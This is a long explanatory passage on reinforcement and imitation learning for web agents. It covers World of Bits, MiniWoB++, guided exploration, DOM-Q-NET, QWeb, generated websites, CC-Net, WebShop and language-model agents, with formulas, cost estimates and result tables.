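Farama warns that 25 of the 128 tasks in its current collection of artificial pages can behave differently across runs with the same settings. The causes include animations, font differences between browsers, and controls that keep some of their state from the previous episode.

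### QAWoB and questions from the public

Researchers devised the tasks and wrote the checking programs for MiniWoB and FormWoB. For QAWoB, they asked crowdworkers, people who do small paid jobs online, to supply the tasks. A crowdworker wrote a question that people could answer using a website, then demonstrated how to find the answer with mouse and keyboard. The demonstration required no software beyond an ordinary browser.

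For example, a question might ask for the highest-rated Italian restaurant in Boston. The agent has to choose the search terms, find the ratings and recognise the answer, whereas a FormWoB instruction lists each value to enter. Because the question has a definite answer, the agent's response can be scored automatically. The stored answer still matches the recorded page even if the restaurant later loses first place.

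The method could in principle produce tasks for any public website, and people who know a site well can write questions without knowing how to program. But it favours tasks that end in a short answer. Few people would write a question about correcting a customer's bill, and a recording could not show whether the correction had worked.

### Imitation first, then reward

The policy that chose the agent's actions was a neural network, a program with many adjustable weights that learns from examples. It combined the image of the page with the text of the instruction and the DOM. If the instruction contains "ONE" and the DOM places a button with that text in a certain rectangle, the network can learn to prefer points inside that rectangle. It can still succeed if the buttons change places in the next episode, because it does not have to memorise a position.

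Training used both behavioural cloning and reinforcement learning. Branavan and colleagues had already shown that the two can coincide. If the reward is 1 for reproducing a person's actions exactly and 0 otherwise, the expected reward equals the probability the policy assigns to those actions, which cloning increases.

Starting with imitation avoids a long search, because a single demonstration already contains the right sequence of actions. Suppose the task is to type "nora" into a text field and click Submit. The task area has 160 × 160 = 25,600 pixels, and the field and the button might cover 800 each, so a random click has about a 1 in 32 chance of hitting the right one. The chance of typing the four letters at random is one in 26⁴, or about one in 457,000. An agent acting at random would complete the whole sequence about once in 468 million attempts, which at ten seconds each would take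 almost 150 years. OpenAI designed its software so that one program could run 20 tasks at once, which would shorten the search to a little over seven years.

On timed tasks, an agent that imitates human demonstrations faithfully also copies the pauses in them. If a person reads for two seconds before clicking and the recorder stores ten screens a second, the demonstration contains about 20 examples of doing nothing and one click. Reinforcement learning can remove the pause because faster episodes receive more reward. It can also correct habits that work for a person but not for the agent, provided the agent succeeds often enough to receive some reward.

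### Results compared with people

Shi and colleagues found that agents trained in these two ways could complete a range of the tasks. But they end their paper by acknowledging that "the gap between agents and humans remains large", a line quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*. Gidey and colleagues also describe the results as low compared with those of human users.

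On the same platform, an agent learned to play the video game Pong in an hour and scored 17 on a scale from −21 to 21. People playing the same version scored only −11 because the game ran at high speed, so speed was not the agents' main problem. Unlike Pong, which gives a result after every rally and always has the same aim, a web task gives one result at the end, and its instruction can change with every episode.

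OpenAI reported that its agents were mostly learning to use common controls such as buttons, lists and sliders. On some browser tasks, reinforcement learning failed because the agents did not find successful actions to learn from, but behavioural cloning, which learns from demonstrations, solved the same tasks.

The tasks in Farama's list also require very different skills, which helps to explain why some were much harder than others.

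| Type of task | Example | Why it is easy or hard to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Single click | Click one of two buttons | Random clicks often succeed |
| Adjusting a control | Set a slider to a given value | The agent has to stop at the right point |
| Typing | Enter a name and password | Random typing almost never succeeds |
| Dragging | Sort numbers into order | The mouse button has to stay down during each move |
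| Calculation or counting | Solve an equation for x | The agent has to learn some mathematics as well as the page |
| Several steps | Find an email and reply to it | One early mistake can spoil the episode |

People already have most of these skills. A person who has never seen the email page knows what "reply" means and expects a button for it. An agent that starts with random weights has to learn this, and how to use the mouse, from demonstrations and rewards. The equation is an extreme case because a person's recorded clicks show the answer but not the calculation.

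Andrej Karpathy, one of the paper's five authors, later concluded that the project had come "way too early". He told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that an agent pressing keys and clicking at random receives too little reward to learn from, however much computing power it uses. In his view, the project lacked a language model already trained on large amounts of text.

OpenAI returned to the idea with ChatGPT agent, a computer-use agent. Its developers code-named part of the project "World of Bits 2". They started from an existing model and then improved it with reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder, one developer said in an interview that training used roughly 100,000 times as much computing power as in 2017, though he did not know the exact figure. Because the starting model and the amount of computing power both changed, the comparison does not show how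 much each contributed.

Karpathy's criticism applies more to the agents than to the tasks, which other researchers soon used to test better methods. In *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (2018), Liu, Guu and colleagues addressed the sparse rewards and extended the task collection into MiniWoB++. A later agent, CC-Net, reached human-level scores on MiniWoB++.

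### What short tasks made possible and what they left out

A task that takes ten seconds and is scored automatically is easy to repeat, so researchers could compare training methods on thousands of episodes and see where each one failed. An office process, by contrast, may take half an hour, and somebody may have to inspect the result. The small pages also tested skills separately, so if an agent could choose a date but not drag an item, its developers knew what to work on.

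These advantages have kept the tasks in use for almost ten years. *LifeMem* (2026), a study of agents that reuse past experience, combines MiniWoB++ with tasks on real websites so that agents can progress from simpler pages to harder ones. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) uses the small pages to test basic skills, alongside much longer tasks in business software. The platform also influenced later benchmarks such as WebShop, a simulated online shop for training agents. One of WebShop's creators calls the platform a core inspiration in a 2022 review of the paper, also titled *World of Bits*.

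But a good score on MiniWoB is weak evidence that an agent can do office work. *OpenHands* (2024), which tested a web agent on several benchmarks, points out that the MiniWoB++ tasks need few steps, stay on one page and come with detailed directions. An employee rarely gets such directions. If her manager asks her to sort out a supplier's complaint, she has to work out which systems to open and in what order. *WARC-Bench* (2025) uses archived web pages to test tasks such as operating a date picker or extracting information from a page. Its developers found a lack of tests at this level, between the simplest tests and complete workflows.

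Farama also excludes five tasks from its main lists because an agent has to wait for something to happen before it acts, and it offers versions of six others without animations or similar delays. These choices make experiments easier to repeat, but they remove one of the most common problems for office bots, which have to recognise when a slow page is ready.

MiniWoB includes a login task, but the instruction contains the user name and password, so the agent does not need its own account, a password vault or a code sent to a phone. The agent also cannot do lasting damage, because each episode starts with a fresh page. The penalty for deleting the wrong email is the same as for clicking the wrong button, although in an office the deletion could be permanent and the wrong click might not matter.

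The scoring also gives an agent no reason to ask for help. Under the rule used in most later papers, any episode that doesn't end in success earns −1, whether the agent entered a wrong amount or stopped because the instruction was unclear. An agent that is only 10 per cent sure of an answer should still guess, because guessing earns −0.8 on average and stopping earns −1. An RPA bot in the same position should record an exception and leave the case for a person. An agent could learn to do this only if the checking program penalised stopping less than a wrong answer.

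Recorded websites, such as the airline forms, stay as they were on the day of the recording, so they leave out the changes that broke the hospital's bot. MiniWoB varies its instructions and often its layouts, so an agent cannot rely on fixed coordinates, but these variations come from a program that the researchers wrote. To find out whether an agent can cope with a redesign, researchers would need to train it only on a recording of a site from before the change and test it on a recording from after.

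## Learning by reward on web forms: guided exploration, page structure and curricula

Suppose a page has 30 clickable elements and a task takes five correct clicks in the right order. An agent that clicks at random needs 30⁵, or 24.3 million, attempts on average to succeed. At one attempt a second, that takes about 281 days. If hints narrow the choice to three elements at each step, the average falls to 3⁵, or 243, attempts, which takes about four minutes. Cutting the choices tenfold at each of the five steps cuts the expected number of attempts by a factor of 100,000. But if the hints exclude the correct element at even one step, the agent never succeeds.

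The World of Bits agents often failed because they found too few rewards to learn from. From 2018, researchers tried to help agents succeed more often by narrowing their choices, building the structure of web pages into their networks, or giving them easier tasks first.

### Turning a demonstration into a loose script

A large network trained to imitate only a few demonstrations can memorise their pages without learning the task. Liu and colleagues therefore used demonstrations to limit which actions the agent tries, rather than training its network on them directly. They called this method workflow-guided exploration.

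A workflow is a list of steps such as "click an email title, click a Forward button, type an address into a text box, click Send". It resembles an RPA script in which somebody has left the details open. Suppose a demonstrator receives the goal "Forward Bob's message to Alice" and clicks Bob's name in the inbox. The program also receives the goal as three fields (task: forward, from: Bob, to: Alice). It then lists the descriptions that fit the click, including these:

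```
Click(Text("Bob"))            an element with the text "Bob"
Click(Text(Field("from")))    an element with the text of the "from" field
Click(Tag("div"))             any element of the type "div"
```

These descriptions, or constraints, work much like selectors. If the next goal is to forward Carol's message to Dan, the first constraint matches nothing or the wrong email, the second matches Carol's name, and the third may match 20 elements, most of them irrelevant. Someone building an RPA bot has to decide how specific a selector should be, whereas this agent learns that by trying the constraints and seeing which ones lead to a reward.

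The program lists constraints for each of the four actions in the demonstration, and a workflow takes one constraint from each list. With ten constraints per action, there are 10,000 workflows. The program also adds shortcuts that skip an action, in case the demonstrator clicked on the background by accident.

### Choosing a workflow

At the start of an attempt, the agent picks a demonstration d whose goal has the same fields as the current one. At each step t, it chooses a constraint z with this probability:

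π(z | d, t) = exp(ψ(z, t, d)) / Σ exp(ψ(z′, t, d))

Here ψ(z, t, d) is an adjustable number for each constraint, and the sum covers every constraint z′ that fits the demonstrated action. The agent then picks at random among the actions that satisfy the chosen constraint on the current page. If 20 elements match, each has a probability of 1/20.

Suppose there are only the three constraints above and all start with ψ = 0, so each has a probability of one third. The chance of clicking Carol's name is then (0 + 1 + 1/20) / 3 = 0.35. If each of the other three steps has the same chance of success, the agent forwards the email about once in 67 attempts, compared with once in 810,000 for random clicks among 30 elements.

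After each attempt, training raises ψ for the constraints that allowed successful actions. If ψ for the second constraint rises to 2 while the others stay at 0, that constraint's probability rises to 0.79. If the same change happens at every step, the agent succeeds in about 39 per cent of attempts.

Liu and colleagues call this exploration policy "environment-blind" because it chooses each constraint based only on the demonstration and the step number, not the contents of the page. A scripted bot similarly follows its next step even if the page requires a different one. The policy has few parameters, so it learns quickly, but it can't adapt its plan to a new layout. In tests, it completed only 3 per cent of tasks in a simulated inbox, a much lower share than in this simplified example.

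But a 3 per cent success rate is enough to start learning. The program stores every successful attempt and uses them to train a second policy, a neural network called DOMNET that takes both the page and the goal as input. DOMNET also makes attempts, and the program stores those that succeed. On the same inbox tasks, DOMNET reached 99 per cent. This training resembles behavioural cloning, except that the network imitates the agent's own successes, which can be far more numerous and varied than ten demonstrations.

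### MiniWoB++ and the results

Of the 80 original MiniWoB tasks, Liu and colleagues used the 40 that an agent could complete by clicking elements and typing text from the goal. They collected ten demonstrations of each from crowdworkers, compared with about 200 per task for the World of Bits agents. Their agent had a higher success rate on all but two of the tasks.

Part of the improvement came from easier controls. The agent chose an element instead of a point on the screen, and it entered a whole string from the goal in one action. An agent that types letters at random almost never produces "nora", but one that chooses at random between "nora" and a password is right half the time. However, these controls also reduced the range of tasks the agent could do. *A data-driven approach for learning to control computers* (2022), which introduced CC-Net, points out that many tasks need clicks or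 drags that an agent cannot perform by selecting elements.

To test the exploration method separately from the controls, the researchers also trained DOMNET by cloning the same ten demonstrations, then improved it with reward. They compared the two versions on harder tasks, most of which they wrote for a new collection, MiniWoB++. The new tasks have longer sequences, changing layouts, or goals in ordinary language. The Farama Foundation now uses the name MiniWoB++ for the whole collection, including the original tasks, so average scores on MiniWoB++ are comparable only if they cover the same tasks.

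| Task | Maximum steps | Cloning, then reward | Exploration policy alone | DOMNET with guided exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tick 5 to 12 named boxes | 13 | 0% | 43% | 84% |
| Tick boxes described by synonyms | 7 | 51% | 34% | 94% |
| Tick up to 6 boxes after training on up to 3 | 7 | 64% | 17% | 64% |
| Fill in a form whose fields change order | 4 | 5% | 78% | 100% |
| Fill in a form whose layout changes | 4 | 99% | 9% | 100% |
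| Handle email from an ordinary sentence | 4 | 28% | 0% | 93% |
| Act on every matching social-media post | 12 | 1% | 0% | 0% |

On the 11 tasks for which the paper gives these figures, guided exploration raised the success rate by an average of 42 percentage points. The cloned agent often clicked Submit too early. Every demonstration ended with Submit, but the boxes to tick differed, so Submit was the easiest action to learn. The agent also sometimes kept ticking and unticking the same box.

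Guided exploration did not help when the test required ticking more boxes than in training. It also failed on the last task, where the exploration policy almost never succeeded, so DOMNET had too few successful examples to imitate.

### The hundredfold saving

Liu and colleagues claim that their method improves sample efficiency over behavioural cloning by more than 100 times. They base this on several of the hardest tasks, where guided exploration with 10 demonstrations earned more reward than cloning followed by reinforcement learning with 1,000. The improvement is therefore in the number of demonstrations needed, not in attempts or computing time. It also doesn't apply to every task, since cloning needed only 10 demonstrations to reach 99 per cent on the form with changing layouts.

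Demonstrations of these small tasks are also quick to make. The 200 used for each World of Bits task took about ten minutes, so 1,000 would take about 50 minutes. Avoiding this work is useful but saves only a modest amount of time. The saving would matter more for an office process that takes half an hour to demonstrate once.

The longest test used a copy of Alaska Airlines' mobile search form. The page had more than 200 elements and a typical search took at least 11 actions, so a random agent had less than one chance in 10²⁰ of earning any reward. The agent earned an average reward of 0.97 after one demonstration, and 0.86 after ten demonstrations on a harder version with passenger numbers and seat types. The World of Bits agent earned 0.57 on the simpler version after about 80 demonstrations.

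Because these averages include partial credit, an agent that always got one field out of seven wrong would also score about 0.86. The researchers also replaced the airline's server with a simple substitute and fixed the date at 1 March 2017. In the tests, the agent received new travel details but did not have to use an unfamiliar or redesigned website.

The method needed demonstrations, a checking program and a constraint language designed by someone who understood web pages. More recent work has tried to generate the limits on an agent's actions automatically. *Cracking the Code of Action* (2025) does this with affordances, which describe the actions worth considering on a page. Its agents choose among 4,096 possible actions (four types at each of 1,024 screen positions), but the experiments leave out tasks that involve entering text.

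### DOM-Q-NET and the value of an action

*DOM-Q-NET* (Jia, Kiros and Ba, 2019) trains an agent without demonstrations or hand-written constraints. The agent estimates an action value, Q(s, a), which is the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows the best actions it knows, with later rewards counting slightly less. It generally picks the action with the highest value.

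Training compares each estimate with the reward the agent received plus its highest estimate for the next state. If clicking Submit on a completed form earns a reward, the estimated value of that click rises first. The value of filling in the last field then rises because it leads to the completed form, and so on back to the first action. The agent still has to find the first reward by exploring, but it can store that attempt and learn from it many times.

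Each action has three parts, namely an element, a word from the instruction and a choice between clicking and typing. Some pages had up to 60 elements and some instructions up to 18 words, which makes 1,080 pairs of element and word. Jia and colleagues avoided estimating a value for each pair by splitting the action value into a sum:

Q(s, a) = Q(s, element) + Q(s, word) + Q(s, click or type)

The network now needs only 60 + 18 + 2 = 80 values for a page, and the agent can choose the best element, word and type of action separately.

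This shortcut assumes that the best word does not depend on the element. On an empty login form, "nora" belongs in the name field and "secret" in the password field. "Nora" would have to score higher than "secret" for the name field and lower for the password field, but each word gets one score, whichever field it goes in. The network therefore cannot rate both correct pairs above both wrong ones. The agent can still complete the form by learning a fixed order, such as always filling in the name first, because the scores can change once that field is full.

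### Passing information through the page

DOM-Q-NET uses a graph neural network to pass information between connected elements in the DOM tree. It needs this context to estimate the value of clicking an element. For example, a page may contain six checkboxes with identical descriptions, and only the text beside each one shows which to tick.

If a checkbox and its label "Invoices" have the same parent element, the parent receives information from the label in the first round, and the checkbox receives it from the parent in the second. The network used three rounds for most tasks and seven for a larger social-media page. It then combined information about the element, its neighbours and the whole page into one value. When the researchers removed the information about neighbours, the agent could not learn the checkbox task.

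DOM-Q-NET reached a 100 per cent success rate on most of the tasks that Liu and colleagues had also tested. These included a date picker that earlier agents had failed to master even with demonstrations. A version that used the instruction to identify the most relevant parts of the page also reached 100 per cent on the social-media task, up from 86 per cent.

The agent did not solve the inbox task that DOMNET had completed 99 per cent of the time after ten demonstrations. Jia and colleagues explained that the task had no simple cases from which the agent could start learning. A better network could help the agent learn from a reward, but did not ensure that it would find one.

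One agent could also learn several tasks together. It learned nine tasks in about 63,000 steps, compared with a total of 127,000 for nine separate agents. When two harder tasks were added, the reduction in steps fell from about half to about a third. Some skills, such as finding the right text box, evidently carried over between tasks. But Jia and colleagues tested the agent only on tasks it had trained on, so the results do not show whether it could use a new website.

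### Starting with a partly completed form

In *Learning to Navigate the Web*, Gur, Rueckert and colleagues (2018) used curriculum learning, starting with easier versions of a task and gradually making them harder. Their main test was a flight form with three fields, for the departure airport, the destination and the date. With more than 700 airports and many dates to choose from, the form allows over 14 million different instructions.

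Their agent, QWeb, also estimated action values, but it chose the element first and then the text to type into it, which avoided the mismatch that separate scores can cause on a login form. QWeb also received a measure of how many words each element shared with each field of the instruction, so it did not have to learn hundreds of airport names from rare rewards.

Even with this help, QWeb at first learned to click Submit immediately. A failed attempt earned −1, and each step subtracted another 0.1, so failing after one step gave a total reward of −1.1, compared with −2 after ten steps. Without the step penalty, QWeb either still clicked Submit at once or acted at random until the attempt ended.

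Gur and colleagues dealt with this by having an oracle, a policy that already knows the correct actions, complete part of the form before the agent started. For the instruction to fly from WTK to LON on 21 October, the oracle might enter the departure airport and the date, leaving QWeb only the destination. At the start of training, the oracle completed each field with a probability of about 0.85, so 94 per cent of three-field forms had at most one field left. The probability then fell gradually to zero.

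In another curriculum, the agent started with an empty form but had to complete only part of it, beginning with a single element. With the measure of shared words, each curriculum raised the success rate on the full task above 90 per cent.

A more frequent reward worked even better. After each action, the checking program counted the correct fields and rewarded any increase. Entering the right date earned about a third of a point, and replacing it with a wrong date lost the same amount, so the agent could not collect points by repeatedly entering and erasing the date. With this reward and the measure of shared words, QWeb solved the flight form completely and also solved the social-media task on which guided exploration had scored zero.

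The method still required a lot of knowledge about the task. Rewarding each correct field requires knowing the correct final form, which is easy for a flight search and much harder for a customer's complaint. An oracle that can complete a form already does the agent's job on that form, so training an agent with it is useful mainly if the agent can then handle other forms. But Gur and colleagues tested QWeb only with new instructions for the same form.

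Learning without demonstrations also took longer, though demonstrations did not always lead to a better agent. On several easy tasks, guided exploration needed fewer than 1,000 training steps on average, while QWeb needed more than 3,000, and 96,000 for one login task. On a task with a circular menu, guided exploration reached 52 per cent after 13,000 steps. QWeb took 31,000 steps to reach the same level, but reached 100 per cent after 175,000.

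### Working out the instruction afterwards

Gur and colleagues also trained QWeb without an oracle. An untrained agent has difficulty following an instruction, but a simple program can easily fill in a form with arbitrary values, and almost any completed form is the correct answer to some instruction. For example, if the program enters Boston, Chicago and 12 May, the matching instruction is to fly from Boston to Chicago on 12 May.

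The researchers trained a second network, the instructor, to write this instruction from the completed form. They then gave the instruction to QWeb and rewarded it for each step towards the same completed form. The program could create as many exercises as training required.

The instructor got the whole instruction right 96 per cent of the time, and most of its errors involved the date. These errors made some of the exercises wrong, but QWeb still completed the original task 99 per cent of the time. People no longer had to supply the correct actions, but they did need to provide a program to fill in the fields, a list of airports and examples to train the instructor. The method works best for forms, where the finished page contains nearly everything in the instruction, while a page that says "Message sent" contains much less of it.

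### Generating harder websites

An agent trained separately for each site has much the same maintenance problem as an RPA bot, because it may need retraining after a redesign. In *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*, Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021) therefore trained agents on a changing set of artificial websites that another learned program assembled.

This program, the generator, built sites from 40 ready-made parts, such as text boxes, menus and shopping carts. Twenty-six were part of the task, and 14 were distractions or links. When the generator added a "First name" box, the software also added a first name to the instruction. The generator set the number of pages and the parts on each, and it could add nothing at a given step to keep the site simple.

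A generator rewarded for making agents fail would build sites that nobody could learn from. Gur and colleagues instead trained two agents on each site and rewarded the generator for the difference between the better score and the average:

regret = max(R₁, R₂) − (R₁ + R₂) / 2

If the agents score 0.8 and 0.2, the regret is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. It is zero if they get the same score, whether both succeed or both fail. The generator therefore gets the most reward from difficult but possible sites, which one agent can complete and the other cannot.

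Early in training, both agents failed almost everywhere, so the regret was close to zero and the generator had little to learn from. The researchers therefore added a budget, which penalized the generator for adding parts when even the better agent did badly and rewarded it for adding them when that agent did well. This kept sites simple until an agent could handle them.

The researchers then tested the agents on five kinds of website absent from training, covering login, addresses, payment, flights and shopping. The agents succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time at the easiest level. This was a harder test than giving them new instructions for a familiar form, but the researchers had built the test sites from the same 40 parts as the training sites, so the agents only had to handle new combinations of familiar parts such as text boxes and menus.

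### From ready-made parts to real web data

Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2022) presented an improved version in *Environment Generation for Zero-Shot Compositional Reinforcement Learning*. They reported success rates of 92 to 98 per cent on the five kinds of site, compared with 6 to 20 per cent for an earlier regret-based method. Training took about a week on one processor and used no demonstrations.

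The researchers also replaced the 40 parts with 3,500 from 200 real websites and tested the agents on unseen pages built from real web data. Success rates were much lower.

| Type of site | Easiest level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| Login | 62% | 44% |
| Address | 36% | 38% |
| Payment | 23% | 9% |
| Shopping | 44% | 31% |
| Flight | 29% | 23% |

Gur and colleagues blamed the poor flight results on the training data, which consisted mainly of fields for user names, passwords and addresses. That is plausible, but it means somebody has to collect suitable parts for each kind of work. An invoicing department would need fields for tax codes and payment terms, and examples of how different suppliers' websites present them.

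An agent could fail on even the simplest form if the form's parts were unfamiliar. The agent trained on real web data completed 90 per cent of address tasks on pages made from the original 40 parts, but failed every attempt at a basic MiniWoB task that involves entering text in a single box. An agent trained on the original parts completed that task every time.

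## CC-Net: learning mouse and keyboard use from human demonstrations

Workflows, curricula and generated websites all helped agents find rewards that they rarely found by chance. In 2022, Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind returned to the original plan of World of Bits, which combined imitation with reward, but collected several hundred times as many demonstrations as that project had. *A data-driven approach for learning to control computers* describes the resulting agent, CC-Net (short for Computer Control). On average, it scored as well as people on the MiniWoB++ tasks. A year later, language models came close to that score when given two or three examples per task.

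### 6,300 hours of clicking and typing

The researchers hired 77 people through a crowdsourcing platform and paid them by the hour. Together they recorded more than 2.4 million demonstrations of 104 tasks in about 6,300 hours. That is roughly 23,000 demonstrations and 61 hours per task, with demonstrations averaging nine or ten seconds. World of Bits had only 17 hours of demonstrations, and agents that purely imitated them solved just 5 per cent more tasks than agents acting at random.

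People could do many of the tasks immediately, but others took practice. Most demonstrators had never used a Unix terminal, for example, and had to learn the commands for finding and deleting a file. The researchers discarded the recordings that ended with a reward below 0.5, about 5 per cent of the total. They also removed the demonstrators' pauses, up to ten steps in a row, which produced better agents.

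### What CC-Net receives and what it can do

At each step, CC-Net receives a 165-by-220-pixel image of the page, the instruction and the DOM. The DOM is provided as a list of each element's text, position and state, such as whether a box is ticked. CC-Net also receives a list of texts the task may require, such as the user name and password, so it does not have to type them letter by letter.

Its action has up to four parts:

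| Part | Choices |
|---|---|
| Type of action | Do nothing; move the pointer; click; double-click; press or release the mouse button; scroll up or down; press a key; enter a text |
| Pointer position | A grid of 51 columns and 51 rows |
| Key | A letter, a digit or a combination such as Ctrl+C |
| Text | One item from the list |

To enter the name "nora" in a login form, CC-Net moves the pointer to the name field, clicks, then chooses "enter a text" and "nora". The pointer moves on a grid of 2,601 positions, each about three pixels wide and four high, which is precise enough for most buttons. Because pressing and releasing the mouse button are separate actions, CC-Net can also drag things, unlike DOMNET and DOM-Q-NET.

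The network converts the picture into 154 lists of numbers, one for each region, and each piece of text into a similar list. A transformer, a type of network that learns which parts of its input are relevant to one another, then combines these lists. For instance, it can learn to connect the word "Submit" in the instruction with the element of that name in the DOM. Another component carries over information from earlier steps. Finally, the network assigns a probability to every choice in the table.

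### Training on both signals at once

CC-Net learned from demonstrations and from its own attempts at the same time. Training minimised the sum of two losses, with equal weight:

L = L(reward) + L(imitation), where L(imitation) = −log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that CC-Net assigns to the action a that a person took in situation s. The imitation loss falls from 0.69 to 0.11 when the probability of the recorded click rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The reward loss falls when CC-Net makes its own successful actions more probable.

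As in World of Bits, imitation helps the agent find its first rewards, and reinforcement learning then corrects its mistakes. Combining the two matters most for tasks such as booking a flight, which has more than 1.9 billion variations.

### Scores against people and earlier agents

The paper's per-task scores average about 0.93 for people and 0.94 for CC-Net, where 1 is perfect. Earlier agents had results on 88 of the tasks. On those tasks, the best earlier score for each task, including scores from agents that used curricula or other aids, averages about 0.64, compared with about 0.92 for CC-Net.

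The averages hide large differences in both directions.

| Task | People | CC-Net | Imitation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click a named button | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Log in | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Book a flight | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Click on moving items | 0.18 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Select items in a scrolling list | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Copy and paste a text | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| Repeat a sequence of button signals | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
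| Delete a file in a terminal | 0.88 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

People did badly on the tasks with moving items, most likely because of network delays, so those scores are probably a poor measure of their ability. CC-Net failed to repeat the button signals because it samples the page only about twice a second and often missed a signal. The researchers could not explain why it failed the terminal task, since it managed other tasks that involve pressing keys.

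Some older, more specialised agents also still beat CC-Net on particular tasks. For example, QWeb did better on the flight form, and DOMNET did better at ticking up to 12 boxes, where CC-Net scored 0.71. For a single known form, training with a curriculum could still work better than training on thousands of demonstrations.

CC-Net, trained on all 104 tasks together, did much better than separate agents trained on one task each with the same amount of practice per task, so skills such as typing in a field evidently carried over between tasks. But the researchers tested it only on tasks it had trained on, though with new instructions. They also trained just one agent for each experiment, so small differences in the results may be due to chance.

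### Removing data, reward and the DOM

Humphreys and colleagues tested what CC-Net depended on by training it with fewer demonstrations or without reward. With a thousandth of the demonstrations, about six hours' worth, it memorised the recordings and did no better than an agent trained by reward alone. Its score kept rising as demonstrations were added, up to the full 2.4 million. Imitation alone, even with all the demonstrations, averaged a score of about 0.3, and it worked for single clicks but almost never for a login.

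Removing the DOM, the browser's list of page elements, from CC-Net's input lowered its average score by 75 per cent, while removing the picture lowered it much less. CC-Net operated the mouse like a person, but it mostly read the page from the DOM, as a selector does. It relied on the DOM even in tasks with drawn shapes, because MiniWoB++ describes those shapes there. In one task the agent has to copy distorted letters from an image, but the DOM also contains those letters as text. CC-Net would have been almost unable to use an office program on a remote computer that sends only a picture of the program's window.

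CC-Net coped better without the list of texts. It learned from the demonstrations to highlight a name in the instruction and drag it into the field, which works only if the required text is already on the page.

Other researchers soon built a good agent that used only pixels, so CC-Net's weak result without the DOM came from how it had learned to interpret images. In *From Pixels to UI Actions*, Shaw, Joshi and colleagues (2023) started with a model trained to reconstruct simplified HTML from partly masked screenshots of web pages, then trained it on CC-Net's demonstrations for 59 tasks. By imitation alone it scored 66.5 out of 100, compared with 17.1 for the same network without the HTML reconstruction training.

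The agent Pix2Act improved by trying several sequences of actions on a page and imitating the best ones. It then scored higher than the crowdworkers and almost four times as high as CC-Net did without the DOM. The multiple is an estimate that assumes CC-Net's 75 per cent loss applied equally to these 59 tasks. The search required restarting pages at will, which is not possible with a live payment system.

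### Demonstrations or scripts?

The paper does not state the hourly rate, so this comparison between the cost of the demonstrations and the cost of writing scripts assumes that a demonstrator costs $15 an hour and a developer costs $60. It also assumes that a developer needs four hours to write and test a script for one task.

| | Hours per task | Cost per task | Cost of 104 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
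| Demonstrations | 61 | about $910 | about $94,500 |
| Scripts | 4 | $240 | about $25,000 |

On these assumptions, the scripts are cheaper unless each takes more than about 15 hours to write. Four hours is more than enough to script a click on a named button, which takes a few lines of code. It may be too little for a script that handles email from instructions in ordinary language, because the script needs a rule for every way of phrasing the request. CC-Net scored 1.00 on the email tasks. The table also leaves out the computing power for training and the work of writing a checking program for each task, both of which would make the agent more expensive.

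Humphreys and colleagues call the demonstrations a one-time cost and point out that experiments with more sophisticated methods can soon cost more. That is reasonable for a fixed benchmark, but the interfaces of office software change, and someone would have to check whether the old demonstrations still applied.

The difference is far greater for longer tasks. If an office process takes half an hour, 23,000 demonstrations take 11,500 hours, nearly six years of one employee's time. A company could record its staff during their normal work at little extra cost, but with 1,000 cases a month it would need almost two years to collect that many. The hospital's record system, which changed every quarter, would have changed seven times by then. But with recordings, nobody would have to reduce the procedure to rules, which is what took the hospital and the invoicing company so long.

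Researchers have since looked for demonstrations that take less human work to collect. VentureBeat describes Watch & Learn, a system from Google Cloud and DeepMind that extracts demonstrations from ordinary videos without people having to label each action.

### WebShop and longer tasks

MiniWoB++ tasks mostly stay on one small page. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced a simulated shop in which an agent had to search, compare products, go back and try again. The shop held 1.18 million real products from Amazon, and crowdworkers wrote 12,087 shopping requests for it. One request was for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, with puffy soles, for less than $90.

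The agent could type a search or choose a button by name, so it did not have to control a mouse. When it bought something, a program calculated the reward:

r = type match × (matching attributes + matching options + price within limit) / (requested attributes + requested options + 1)

The sneakers have two requested attributes (waterproof and soft-soled) and one option (the colour). A pair that is right except for the colour scores (2 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.75. As with the flight forms, partial credit makes the average score look better than the purchases were. The best agent earned 62 per cent of the possible reward but bought a fully suitable product only 28.7 per cent of the time. Skilled crowdworkers did so 59.6 per cent of the time, and a simple rule of searching for the whole request and buying the first result succeeded 9.6 per cent of the time.

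WebShop's agents started from language models already trained on large amounts of text. They then learned to search and choose products using about 1,600 human demonstrations, far fewer than CC-Net needed. A model that already connects "good in the rain" with "waterproof" doesn't have to learn that connection from demonstrations.

### Two or three examples per task

Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023), in *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, went further and did not train the model on the tasks at all. They gave a general-purpose language model the page's HTML, the instruction and two or three written examples of similar tasks. The model then worked in stages, checking its own output as it went. To forward Carol's message to Dan, it would proceed like this:

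1. Write a plan, look for problems in it and write a better one.
2. Propose the next action, such as clicking the email from Carol.
3. Rewrite the action so that it names an element that is on the page.
4. Rewrite it again, up to three times, if the program that controls the browser cannot carry it out.

On 55 tasks, this agent scored second only to the full version of CC-Net. It scored 6 per cent higher than the version of CC-Net without the list of texts, which is the fairer comparison because the language model also had to write its own text. It used about 11,000 times fewer demonstrations than CC-Net. Adding a task therefore takes far fewer demonstrations, but this comparison leaves out the enormous amount of text already used to train the language model. The agent also has to run the model several times for each action because it checks every stage.

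The agent did worst when it had to plan many steps ahead, play noughts and crosses or count shapes that it could not see in the HTML. Kim and colleagues left out some common tasks whose HTML was too long for the model. According to *CAAP* (2024), a later paper on an agent that uses only screenshots, the average success rate is above 92 per cent on the chosen tasks but falls to 50.8 per cent if the omitted tasks count as failures. CC-Net's average covers all 104 tasks, so the language model had matched it on about half of the benchmark. The average for *CAAP*'s own agent also falls, from 94.5 per cent on 73 tasks to 63.3 per cent on a wider set of 100.

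### MiniWoB++ in 2026

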